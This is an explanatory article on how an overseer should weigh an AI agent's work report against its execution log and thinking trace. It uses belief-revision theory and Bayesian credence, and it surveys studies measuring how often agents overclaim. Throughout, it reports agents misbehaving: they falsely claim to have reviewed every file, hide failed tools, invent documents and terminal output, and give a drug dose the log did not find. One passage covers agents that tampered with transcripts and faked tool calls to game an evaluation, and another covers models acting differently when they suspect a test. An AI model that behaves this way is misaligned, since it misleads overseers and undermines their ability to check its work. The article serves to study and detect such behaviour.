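# How an overseer should revise beliefs when an AI system's report contradicts the record

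## Reports, traces and what makes them contradict each other

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run commands, read and edit files, and use the results to choose its next step. When it finishes a task, it usually writes a *report* of what it did and how the work turned out. While it works, the software around the model also keeps a record of the commands and their results. Sometimes the report and the record disagree, and the *overseer*, a person or automated monitor, must decide what to believe about the work. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the general form of this problem since the 1980s as *belief revision*, the theory of how a body of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it. Probability theory offers another approach, in which beliefs come in degrees.

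The problem has become practical because people watch less of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes developers who hand over a task and come back to a report, and agents that continue unfinished work from an earlier session's notes. In both cases, the report may be the only account anyone reads.

### One failed test

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, give a hypothetical case small enough to take apart completely. Someone tells an agent to run a test suite (a set of automatic checks on a program) and to say whether all the tests passed. The execution log records a failed test. The agent reports: "All tests passed." Five letters cover what is at stake, with → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not":

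- *p*: all tests passed.
- *r*: the agent reported that *p*.
- *l*: the log records a failed test.
- *R*: *r* → *p*. If the agent reported that all tests passed, they did. The report is accurate.
- *L*: *l* → ¬*p*. If the log records a failed test, not all tests passed. The log is accurate.

It is natural to say that *r* and *l* contradict each other, but they don't. One is a fact about a message and the other is a fact about a file, and in the example both are true. An overseer can open the message and the file and confirm each of them without learning whether the tests passed. The contradiction needs *R* and *L* as well. From *r* and *R* it follows that *p*; from *l* and *L* it follows that ¬*p*. All four together are inconsistent, and any three of them are consistent, so giving up any one removes the contradiction. Whoever keeps the other three is also committed to the falsehood of the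 one that went:

| Given up | What the other three imply | How that could come about |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | The agent did not report *p* | The message belongs to another run, or the overseer misread it |
| *l* | The log does not record a failure | The overseer opened the wrong log |
| *R* | The agent reported *p*, and *p* is false | The report is wrong |
| *L* | The log records a failure, and all tests passed | The logging software mislabelled a result |

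*R* concerns only one report on one question, so an overseer who stops believing *R* has not yet concluded anything about how often this agent's reports are right or whether the agent believed what it wrote.

*L* holds only if the failure in the log and the claim in the report concern the same thing. Suppose the agent runs the suite, sees a failure, repairs the code, runs the suite again and then reports that all tests passed. The log contains a failed test and every line in it is correct, yet *L* is false because the failure belongs to an earlier version of the program. Yang and colleagues therefore compare a claim only with checks of the same target, under the same conditions and in the same state. The same mistake can also make a record seem to support a report when it doesn't. In one of their cases, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy",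 but the healthy result in the records was for an older version of the code, and the new version had not yet started.

### Three things called traces

People use the word "trace" for three kinds of text that differ in who or what produced them.

An *execution log* is the recorded sequence of commands, tool calls and results. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) adds timestamps and call identifiers to this list and separates tool inputs from tool outputs. The separation matters because only tool outputs carry information that came back from outside the model. If an agent types "all tests pass" into a note attached to its code, the log records those words as a tool input, but the test program never produced them.

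A sound log establishes that a command ran and what it returned, but not whether the result supports a larger claim. For example, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on file-review tasks and counts a file as "touched" once a single line unique to it has reached the agent. The agent has then seen some of the file, but may not have read all of it or understood it. A log also doesn't record what the agent believed when it wrote its report, and the log itself can be wrong or someone can alter it.

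A *thinking trace* is the original reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. In Xiao and colleagues' example, the agent's thinking trace reads "One test failed; the suite did not pass." The log is evidence that the test failed, whereas the trace is evidence of what the agent took to be true just before it reported. Using the trace this way assumes that the text reflects the model's judgment, an assumption Xiao and colleagues state openly. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cautions that reading a reasoning trace, which is the model's output, is not the same as observing the computation that produced the answer.

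A model's thinking trace often contains something that its visible answer leaves out, though sometimes the trace lacks it too. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer, and collected 10,506 cases in which the model followed the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words connected with the hint appeared in the thinking trace but not in the visible answer. In 11.8%, they appeared in neither. The figures are rough because Young searched for keywords. The search would miss a paraphrase, and it counted ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern" as mentions of the hint.

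The other experiment tested whether correct answers come with valid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial school-mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, but used quantities at steps where the problem did not call for them. These models are very different from the agents that developers use, and the experiment did not measure whether a trace reflects the model's actual computation. It does show that a model can give a correct answer with an invalid trace, even when nothing in its training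 rewarded concealment.

The overseer often has no thinking trace. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models states that Anthropic returns a summary of the thinking, never the raw chain of thought. Google's equivalent page, *Gemini thinking*, describes an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional summary. Xiao and colleagues do not count such summaries, or explanations a model gives afterwards, as direct evidence of the model's judgment.

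The remaining kind of record, *written accounts* of the steps supposedly taken, looks the most like a log and deserves the least weight as one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which a chatbot that couldn't run code presented invented "output" as real. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) lists fake terminal logs among the failures of coding assistants. A terminal printout that an agent pastes into its message shows that the agent wrote those lines, so it is part of the report. It may help the overseer decide where to look, but an overseer who files it under *l* counts the agent's word twice, once as testimony and once as the check on that testimony. "Trace" is best kept for records made while the system worked, namely execution logs and thinking traces.

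### Contradicted, unsupported, left out

A report can be poor without contradicting the log. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, and they note that the second kind may still be true. In one of their cases, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for errors and bad style in source code, and filtered the output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line shows that the check ran, but not that it found nothing. A later check found a formatting error, but when the agent wrote its report, the visible record was compatible with both clean and faulty code.

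The same thing happens in the running example if the log shows the test command starting and then breaks off. The overseer has *r* and perhaps *R*, but no *l*. There is no inconsistency, so the overseer doesn't have to give anything up, but should notice that *p* now depends entirely on *R*. Vineis and colleagues call a matter "ungrounded" when an agent acts as if it were settled but the trace holds no evidence for it. They warn that such a mismatch does not establish that a tool failed or that the agent was wrong.

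Wang and colleagues define the difference exactly. Evidence *supports* a claim if taking the evidence as given makes the claim better warranted by more than some threshold, which evaluators must fix in advance. Two contents *contradict* each other if they cannot both hold at the same time. This relation is symmetric and does not determine which of the two to keep. The definition compares contents, *p* with ¬*p*, so it applies only after the overseer has read the message and the log at face value, a step that the four-sentence version includes.

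Missing evidence can contradict a report, but only with an added premise that the record is complete. Smyth and colleagues call it overclaiming when an agent reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition has the advantage of needing no theory of the agent's intentions. It does need a complete transcript, because the evidence is that no line of the file ever reached the agent. Some agents hand part of a job to helper agents whose activity is recorded separately. Smyth and colleagues collect those records before they measure anything, since otherwise a file that a helper had read would look unread. *L* relies on the premise "if the log shows no reading of the file, no reading took place", which is only as good as the log's coverage.

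In an *omission*, the agent makes no report *r* about *p*. Suppose it writes "I ran the suite and updated the parser" without giving the result. The overseer who reads the log concludes ¬*p* from *l* and *L*, and no claim by the agent contradicts that conclusion. Whether the omission counts as misconduct depends on what one is measuring. Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete file reviews by whether the agent admits the gap, leaves it unmentioned or claims full coverage, and they call the last two misleading. Xiao and colleagues restrict their definition of an honesty defect to explicit claims, which excludes silence. Both choices are reasonable. An overseer who took the silence to mean success was also assuming that the agent would have mentioned a failure, and the log counts against that assumption.

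### What follows from a contradiction

A sentence is a *logical consequence* of a set of sentences if it cannot be false while all of them are true. A set is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from it. In classical logic, every sentence follows from an inconsistent set. Given *p*, it follows that *p* or *q*, for any *q*, because an "or" sentence needs only one true side. Given ¬*p* as well, *p* is false, so *q* must be true. If *q* is "the agent deleted the customer database", a monitor that accepted *r*, *l*, *R* and *L*, together with all their classical consequences, would have to accept both that the agent deleted the database and that it did not.

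How much damage this does depends on how the overseer's beliefs are stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) distinguishes two ways. A *belief set* contains some sentences and everything that follows from them. A *belief base* contains only the sentences that someone accepts in their own right. The only inconsistent belief set is the whole language, so an overseer who ends up with it can no longer tell what they believed from what they did not. Inconsistent belief bases can differ from one another. The base {*r*, *l*, *R*, *L*} is inconsistent, but it is still a list of four sentences, and the overseer can go through them and consider which to remove. All four are needed to derive the contradiction, so together they form what the encyclopedia calls a *kernel*, a minimal set that implies a given sentence.

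Bases also record why someone believes a thing. Suppose two overseers both believe *p* before the log arrives. One has the base {*r*, *R*} and believes *p* only because the agent reported it. The other ran the tests personally and has the base {*r*, *R*, *p*}. Their belief sets are identical, since *p* follows from *r* and *R*. If both then learn that the message came from a different job, they withdraw *r*. The first overseer no longer has any ground for *p* and gives it up, while the second keeps it. This is a reason for anyone supervising an agent to store "the agent reported that the tests passed" as its own entry, rather than writing down "the tests passed" as though somebody had checked.

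### Degrees of belief

So far the overseer either accepts a sentence or does not. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and Bayes' rule gives the new credence in *p* after learning *l*:

P(*p* | *l*) = P(*l* | *p*) P(*p*) / [P(*l* | *p*) P(*p*) + P(*l* | ¬*p*) P(¬*p*)]

The vertical bar means "given". As an invented example, suppose that after reading the report, the overseer has a credence of 0.8 that all tests passed. Whatever the agent reports, logs of this kind record a failure in 95 of 100 runs where a test did fail, and in 1 of 100 runs where none did. If the log records a failure, the top of the fraction is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and the bottom is 0.008 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.198, so the new credence in *p* is about 0.04. The credence falls this far because of the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis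 than under the other. Here it is 95 to 1 in favour of a failed test.

If the overseer has looked at both the message and the file and is certain of *r* and *l*, then *R* is true exactly when *p* is, and *L* is true exactly when *p* is not. The overseer's credences in *R* and *L* must therefore add up to 1. With the numbers above, they are about 0.04 for *R* and 0.96 for *L*. The overseer doesn't have to reject either one, but cannot raise one credence without lowering the other by the same amount.

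## How often AI agents' reports conflict with their traces

The overseer in the example started from an invented credence of 0.8 that the tests had passed. Since late 2025, several groups have measured how often agents' reports don't match their traces, and an overseer could try to use those rates instead. The published rates range from about 13% to more than 90%, largely because the studies count different things.

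### Reviews that the agents could have finished

OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues' September 2026 benchmark, gives agents five long but possible tasks. They are a planning brief based on a software team's backlog, a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and three code reviews: a security audit, an infrastructure review, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. All the files for a task fit into each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of room does not explain a skipped file. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything and ask them to say how they scoped the review.

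A program measures coverage by counting the files the agent touched. A file counts if the agent read at least one of its unique lines, whether by opening the file, searching it or printing many files at once. This test is lenient, and 17.8% of runs that touched every file had read less than half of the unique lines. A language model then compares the coverage result with the agent's final message and saved report, and decides what the agent claimed about its coverage.

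Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Each task also contained one to four planted defects, which show what a model can miss by skipping a file.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
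| Incomplete, and the agent left it unmentioned | 213 (18.7%) | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed full coverage | 409 (35.9%) | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. But an overseer who has only the report needs to know what share of the reports claiming a full review are false. The table shows that agents made this claim falsely in 409 runs and could have made it truthfully in at most 366, so at least 53% of such claims were false.

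Agents that falsely claimed full coverage also missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Differences in what the agents read explain most of this. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap in coverage missed even more defects, but they had warned the reader. Even the agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects, so an overseer who confirms from the log that an agent touched every file still can't conclude that there were no defects to find.

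Comparisons between models depend heavily on whether omissions count as misreporting. When their reviews were incomplete, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage 9.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 59.0% of the time. But Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in a further 65.9% of its incomplete reviews, which Opus 5 never did. If omissions count, Opus 5 has the lowest misreporting rate of all twelve models.

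Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring helper agents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest. The helpers increased coverage overall, but when a review with helpers was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rate could easily be much lower for a request to read three short files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

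### Tasks that the agents could not finish

An obstacle changes what the rate means. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something blocked the direct route to success. They call it *upward deception* when an agent hides its failure from the person it works for, and define it by a comparison:

Φ(*R_f*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *R_f* is the final report and *τ* is the full record of the run. The function Φ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only when the report presents success and the record shows failure. Despite its name, the formula doesn't measure intent, so it can't determine whether such a report is a lie.

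When the file-reading tool failed, agents answered without disclosing the failure in 62.5% of runs on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, the average was 76.4%. Another set of tasks paired an unreadable file with a readable one with a similar name. In 53.6% of those runs, agents used the substitute without mentioning it.

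The remaining tasks asked for a document that the agents could not download. When the download tool was missing, the agents failed to report the problem in 72% of runs, and in 22.3% they wrote and saved a false version of the document. When the document did not exist online, they failed to report the problem in 60.7% of runs and saved a false version in 45.0%. The researchers counted an invented document as honest if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic. Some answers directly contradict the traces. In one case, the log recorded "Dose found: None" and the agent then gave a specific dose for a drug.

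All these rates take the obstacle as given. They estimate how probable concealment is *if* the agent is blocked, whereas an overseer reading a report of success wants to know how probable it is that the agent was blocked. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent reports success in 62.5% of blocked tasks and in every task that is not blocked. If 5% of tasks are blocked, then

P(blocked | success reported) = 0.05 × 0.625 / (0.05 × 0.625 + 0.95) ≈ 0.03.

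If half of all tasks are blocked, the probability for the same agent is 0.38. An overseer who knows that the file reader was down that morning should be much more suspicious than one who knows of no such problem. OverclaimBench has no deliberate obstacles, so it measures both how often agents fall short and how often they mislead the reader when they do. Agents fell short in 67.9% of runs and misled the reader in 80.4% of those, or about 55% of all runs.

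The overseer's instructions also affect how often agents disclose failures. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anything that went wrong, non-disclosure fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for a DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2, and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. Removing a required answer format cut the DeepSeek model's rate from 87.5% to 47.5%. Demanding a one-word answer may therefore make an undisclosed failure more likely.

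Training against one kind of obstacle does not necessarily help with another. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the requested document did not exist, but failed to do so in 72.5% of runs when the download tool was missing. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception explains GPT-5's better results. Smyth and colleagues add that OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which reduced its false claims. In their own tests, the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

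Guo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. For newer models, developers publish *system cards*, which describe their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception in coding and with a broken search tool, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in two tests these models left obstacles, such as a missing file, out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made the omissions much rarer. An overseer who upgrades from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has no reason to assume that reports of obstacles have improved along with the work.

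Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards score "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from helper agents without checking them. Instructions can also make false claims more likely. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often followed system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that asked for claims it knew to be false.

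### Reports from ordinary coding work

The best available figures for everyday use come from real sessions. Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where they could. After they removed texts that were not clearly work reports, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%).

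Most reports make several claims, but an overseer may want to check only one, such as *all tests passed*. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Its published precision and recall imply that the researchers had marked 484 of those claims, about 21%, as unfaithful.

The unfaithful claims were unevenly spread across reports. The 409 reports averaged nearly six claims each. If every report had made that many claims, each with an independent 21% chance of being unfaithful, about 73% of reports would have contained at least one unfaithful claim. The researchers found at least one in only 37% of reports, and 57 reports contained three or more. Longer reports have more room for error, which may explain some of this. Still, an overseer who catches one unfaithful claim has reason to check the rest of that report more closely.

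These counts include claims that went beyond the records without contradicting them, but the researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because nobody had tested it. The sessions come from public repositories whose developers had agreed to logging, and abandoned work may have left no log. Yang and colleagues therefore present 37% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all coding agents.

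To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they used a separate collection, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 of these claims. A few belong to more than one category:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done", but had pushed the code to the wrong branch |
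| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending items, and the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio, but no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged before the fix existed |

The failed-test example would be a wrong report of a check's outcome, a subtype of misreported observations that accounts for only 21 of the 339 claims. Much more often, the log records successful steps and the agent claims more than those steps achieved. The agent that reported "Done" had also passed 225 tests. To see the problem, an overseer had to know which branch the user needed, because the test results did not show it.

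### Who decides that there is a conflict

A program can establish that no line of a file reached an agent, but deciding whether the agent *claimed* to have read the file requires interpretation. Even OverclaimBench uses a language model for this. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and wrote that it "should start normally". The plugin hung when the user tried it. The researchers counted the report as unfaithful, though they acknowledged that "should" expressed some uncertainty. In the notation of the example, people can disagree about *r*, whether the agent reported that *p* at all.

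In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) show how large such disagreements can be. They gave nine models the opening requests from 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a scientific-agent service run by their company, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three language models judged every run. Each judge received the final answer, a digest of the tool calls and access to the output files, with the tested model's name hidden. Overclaiming was the most common of 16 possible failure tags, appearing in 31.4% of the judges' assessments. At least one judge applied it to 54.4% of runs, at least two to 26.9%, and all three to 12.9%.

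In about half of the runs tagged for overclaiming, only one judge had applied the tag. The figures imply that when one judge tagged a run, another judge chosen at random agreed about 56% of the time. The judges were detecting something real, but they differed widely on where overclaiming begins. If they had applied tags at the same overall rate but independently, all three would have tagged at most about 3% of runs.

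Part of the trouble is probably that overclaiming in science includes more than contradicting a log. Of the runs tagged for statistical malpractice, 92% were also tagged for overclaiming, and no execution log can show whether a statistical conclusion is too strong. No human scored any of the runs, so it is unknown which judge's scores are closest to an expert's. One judge, gpt-5.6-sol, was also among the models tested, and it scored its own work more generously than the other judges' scores would predict.

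When a monitor flags a contradiction between a report and the trace, the overseer learns that *this monitor judged* the two to conflict. The overseer should enter that judgment in the belief base separately, just as with the agent's report, and include the passage and the log line so that someone can check it. The check takes seconds and little interpretation if the passage is "All tests passed" and the log line records a failure of the same tests, but a second judge may well disagree when the disputed claim is that an analysis is "robust".

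Even an admission by the agent may not settle the matter. Yang and colleagues began their study of admitted problems with 395 claims. They could not classify 56 of them (14%), even though the agent had conceded every one, because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. An admission is another statement from the same source, so it also needs checking when the trace lacks the relevant evidence.

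Occasionally the trace is wrong. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game a security evaluation. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by the independent evaluator METR that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. This rate comes from an extreme incident and would be a poor estimate for an ordinary test run. Still, an overseer should give *L* a lower credence when the agent could write to its own log.

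### Choosing a starting estimate

The most useful rate is the one for claims most similar to the one being judged. When an overseer has no log and a 2026 agent reports that it has read every file in a long review, OverclaimBench supports a credence below one half. For a typical single claim in a coding report, the figures from Yang and colleagues suggest about 0.8. This happens to equal the invented number in the example, but claims about test results may be more or less reliable than average.

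The choice of starting credence matters much less once a good log is available. With the log error rates from the example, a recorded failure lowers a starting credence of 0.8 to 0.04, and one of 0.47 to 0.01. Either way, the overseer should conclude that a test almost certainly failed. But an overseer who started at 0.99 would end up at 0.51 and might reasonably dismiss the log as a glitch. The most important practical lesson from the rates is probably that none of these studies justifies starting at 0.99 on the agent's word alone.

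Averages across models are much less informative about a particular agent than about agents overall. On the same K-Bench tasks, judges tagged 6.4% of assessments for the best model and 68.2% for the worst. The average is only a provisional estimate until the overseer has checked some of the agent's own reports on the same kind of work.

It is also uncertain how well test results carry over to real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The concern probably extends to the generally available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little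 indication of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If agents report more carefully when they suspect a test, the rates from OverclaimBench underestimate those in ordinary work.

Overseers rarely pick reports at random. Someone who opens a log because the program crashed is looking at a case where failure is more likely, and should start with less credence in the report than the sampled rates suggest. The 69.3% figure for overstated success applies only to cases where a user has noticed a problem and the agent has admitted it. It can help an overseer decide where to look for the error in such a report, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the next report is to contain one.

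## Belief revision: what exactly is the new information?

A starting credence expresses how much the overseer trusts a report, but it doesn't specify what the overseer has learned from it. When the message "All tests passed" arrives, the new information could be *p*, that all tests passed, or *r*, that the agent reported that they did. In the standard theory of belief revision, this choice determines whether the agent's report can override the log.

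### The standard theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published this theory in 1985, and it is known by their initials, AGM. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had been studying how beliefs relate to "if" sentences. AGM has no degrees of belief, so an overseer accepts a sentence, accepts its negation, or accepts neither.

Let *K* be the overseer's belief set, and let Cn(*A*) be everything that follows logically from the sentences in *A*, so that *K* = Cn(*K*). AGM has three operations, which apply to any sentence *s*:

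- *Expansion*, *K* + *s*, adds *s* and removes nothing. It equals Cn(*K* ∪ {*s*}), where ∪ means "together with".
- *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *s*, adds nothing and removes enough beliefs that *s* no longer follows.
- *Revision*, *K* ∗ *s*, adds *s* and removes enough old beliefs to stay consistent.

The *Levi identity*, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

*K* ∗ *s* = (*K* ÷ ¬*s*) + *s*

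To accept *s*, the overseer first stops believing that *s* is false and then adds *s*. Adding *s* is mechanical, but the first step is difficult because there is usually more than one way to stop believing something. AGM's standard method is to list the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply ¬*s*, select the best of them, and keep only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. AGM does not specify what makes a subset "best".

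An operation can be built this way if and only if it satisfies six basic postulates. Below, ∈ means "belongs to", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ↔ means "if and only if".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *s* = Cn(*K* ∗ *s*) | The overseer accepts whatever follows from the new beliefs |
| Success | *s* ∈ *K* ∗ *s* | The overseer accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *s* ⊆ *K* + *s* | The overseer adds only what follows from *s* and the old beliefs |
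| Vacuity | If ¬*s* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *s* = *K* + *s* | If *s* does not conflict with the old beliefs, the overseer keeps them all |
| Consistency | If *s* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *s* | The new beliefs are consistent unless *s* contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | If *s* ↔ *t* is a logical truth, then *K* ∗ *s* = *K* ∗ *t* | Rewording the information makes no difference |

These postulates allow some strange revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who, whenever *s* conflicts with *K*, discards every old belief and keeps only *s* and its consequences. This satisfies all six postulates, but an overseer who did it after one surprising test result would lose even their belief about which project the tests belonged to. Later researchers proposed extra conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

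### Revising by the claim

Suppose the overseer has read the log and trusts both sources, so that *K* = Cn({*l*, *L*, *R*}). Together, *l* and *L* imply ¬*p*. Adding *R* then implies ¬*r*, meaning that the agent did not report that all tests passed. An overseer who has seen the failure and thinks the agent's report will be accurate should expect this before the message arrives.

If the overseer enters the message as *p*, the new belief set must contain *p* (Success). Since *l* and *L* together imply ¬*p*, the overseer cannot keep both (Consistency). An overseer who keeps *l* must conclude that the log is inaccurate, and one who keeps *L* must conclude that the log records no failure, despite having just read one there. The overseer could also give up both, but cannot conclude that the report is false, because every revision by *p* contains *p*.

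Stranger still, an overseer who accepts the claim as true also comes to believe that the report is accurate. *R* is the sentence *r* → *p*, and a conditional of this kind is true whenever its second part is true. So *p* implies *R*, and Closure puts *R* in the new belief set too. This happens even if the overseer started with only *l* and *L* and had no opinion about the agent.

The order of reading also matters more than it should. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern object in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* that Success creates an overwhelming bias towards whatever someone observed last. Suppose one overseer reads the log, enters ¬*p*, then reads the report and enters *p*. Another reads them in the opposite order. The first now believes that all tests passed, and the second that they did not. Agents usually write their reports at the end of a run, so an overseer who follows events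 as they happen will end up believing the report.

### Revising by the event

Suppose the overseer enters *r* instead. This also conflicts with *K*, which contains ¬*r*, but deriving ¬*r* takes all three of *l*, *L* and *R*, so giving up any one of them is enough to resolve the conflict. Success now requires the overseer to accept only that the agent sent the message, which anyone can confirm by looking at it.

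Unlike revision by *p*, this lets the overseer conclude that the report is false, by giving up *R*. The overseer can check *l* by opening the file again, so in practice the choice is between giving up *L* and giving up *R*. The overseer keeps the more entrenched belief, meaning the one they are more reluctant to give up. An overseer who can't decide may give up both, keeping *r* and *l* but taking no view on whether the tests passed.

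The order in which the overseer reads the log and the message no longer has to matter, because the same four sentences conflict either way. If *R* is the one the overseer would give up first, the overseer gives it up in both cases.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, separate the same two things for an unreliable sensor. They treat the reading as a reliable observation and separately model how it relates to the state of the world. A report and a line in a log are both readings in this sense. An overseer should add both to the belief set as events, and use *R* or *L* to draw any conclusion about the tests.

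This makes little difference when nothing is wrong. If *K* contains *R* and nothing that conflicts with *r*, then under Vacuity the overseer simply adds *r*, and *p* follows. The overseer believes that the tests passed, just as if the claim had been added directly. The difference matters only if the overseer later loses confidence in *R* and *p* has no other support.

The overseer may also need to record when the event happened. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) distinguishes revision, which corrects a description of a fixed world, from *update*, which records that the world has changed. If the agent repaired the code after the logged failure but before reporting success, the overseer can accept both the failure and the later success, as long as each sentence includes a time.

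### What the event is evidence for

An overseer can learn more from a report than its content alone. Suppose a suite has 50 tests and the agent writes "49 tests passed." Nothing follows logically about the other test, but most readers would suspect that it failed, because an agent that had seen 50 passes would probably have said so. AGM can't account for this inference if the overseer enters only the report's content. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* states the underlying assumption that observations "provide no extra information" beyond the fact that they are true.

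Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the point with a salary survey. The surveyor thinks someone earns $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. People who answer several surveys usually exaggerate in one of two ways: they add $20,000 every time, or they add $10,000, then $20,000, then $30,000. If the first two answers are $60,000 and $70,000, the surveyor should conclude that the person earns $50,000, a figure that appears in neither answer. Similarly, if an agent wrote "All tests passed" whenever the test command finished, its message would be good evidence that the command had finished but poor evidence that the tests had passed.

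A statement from a mostly accurate source can even be evidence against itself. In another version of the survey, people who earn more than $100,000 usually leave the question blank, and some people who earn $90,000 round up. An answer of "$100,000" then makes $90,000 more plausible, even if most people who earn that much and answer give the right figure. The update depends on the likelihood ratio of the particular answer.

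To bring this into belief revision, Boutilier and colleagues use ranks instead of probabilities. A rank is a whole number that measures how surprising a possibility is, with 0 meaning unsurprising. A person believes whatever is true in every possibility of rank 0. After an observation, the person takes each possibility's rank and adds a number for how surprising the observation would be if that possibility were true. The person then subtracts the smallest total from all the totals, so that the lowest rank is 0 again.

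Suppose the log has left the overseer with rank 0 for ¬*p* and rank 2 for *p*. A report that all tests passed has surprise 0 if they did and 1 if they did not. After one report, the totals are 2 for *p* and 1 for ¬*p*, and subtracting 1 from each gives the second row below.

| Evidence so far | Rank of *p* | Rank of ¬*p* | The overseer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 2 | 0 | A test failed |
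| Log and one report | 1 | 0 | A test failed, but less firmly |
| Log and two reports | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Log and three reports | 0 | 1 | All tests passed |

The first report does not change the overseer's beliefs, but it affects how easily later evidence could change them. Boutilier and colleagues prove more generally that if a statement is always less surprising when it is true than when it is false, enough repetitions will convince anyone who has not ruled it out.

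An overseer should still be wary of the last row, because asking an agent the same question three times is not a sensible way to overturn a log. The calculation assumes that each report depends only on the facts, not on earlier reports. That is a poor assumption for an agent that can see its previous answers and may repeat them.

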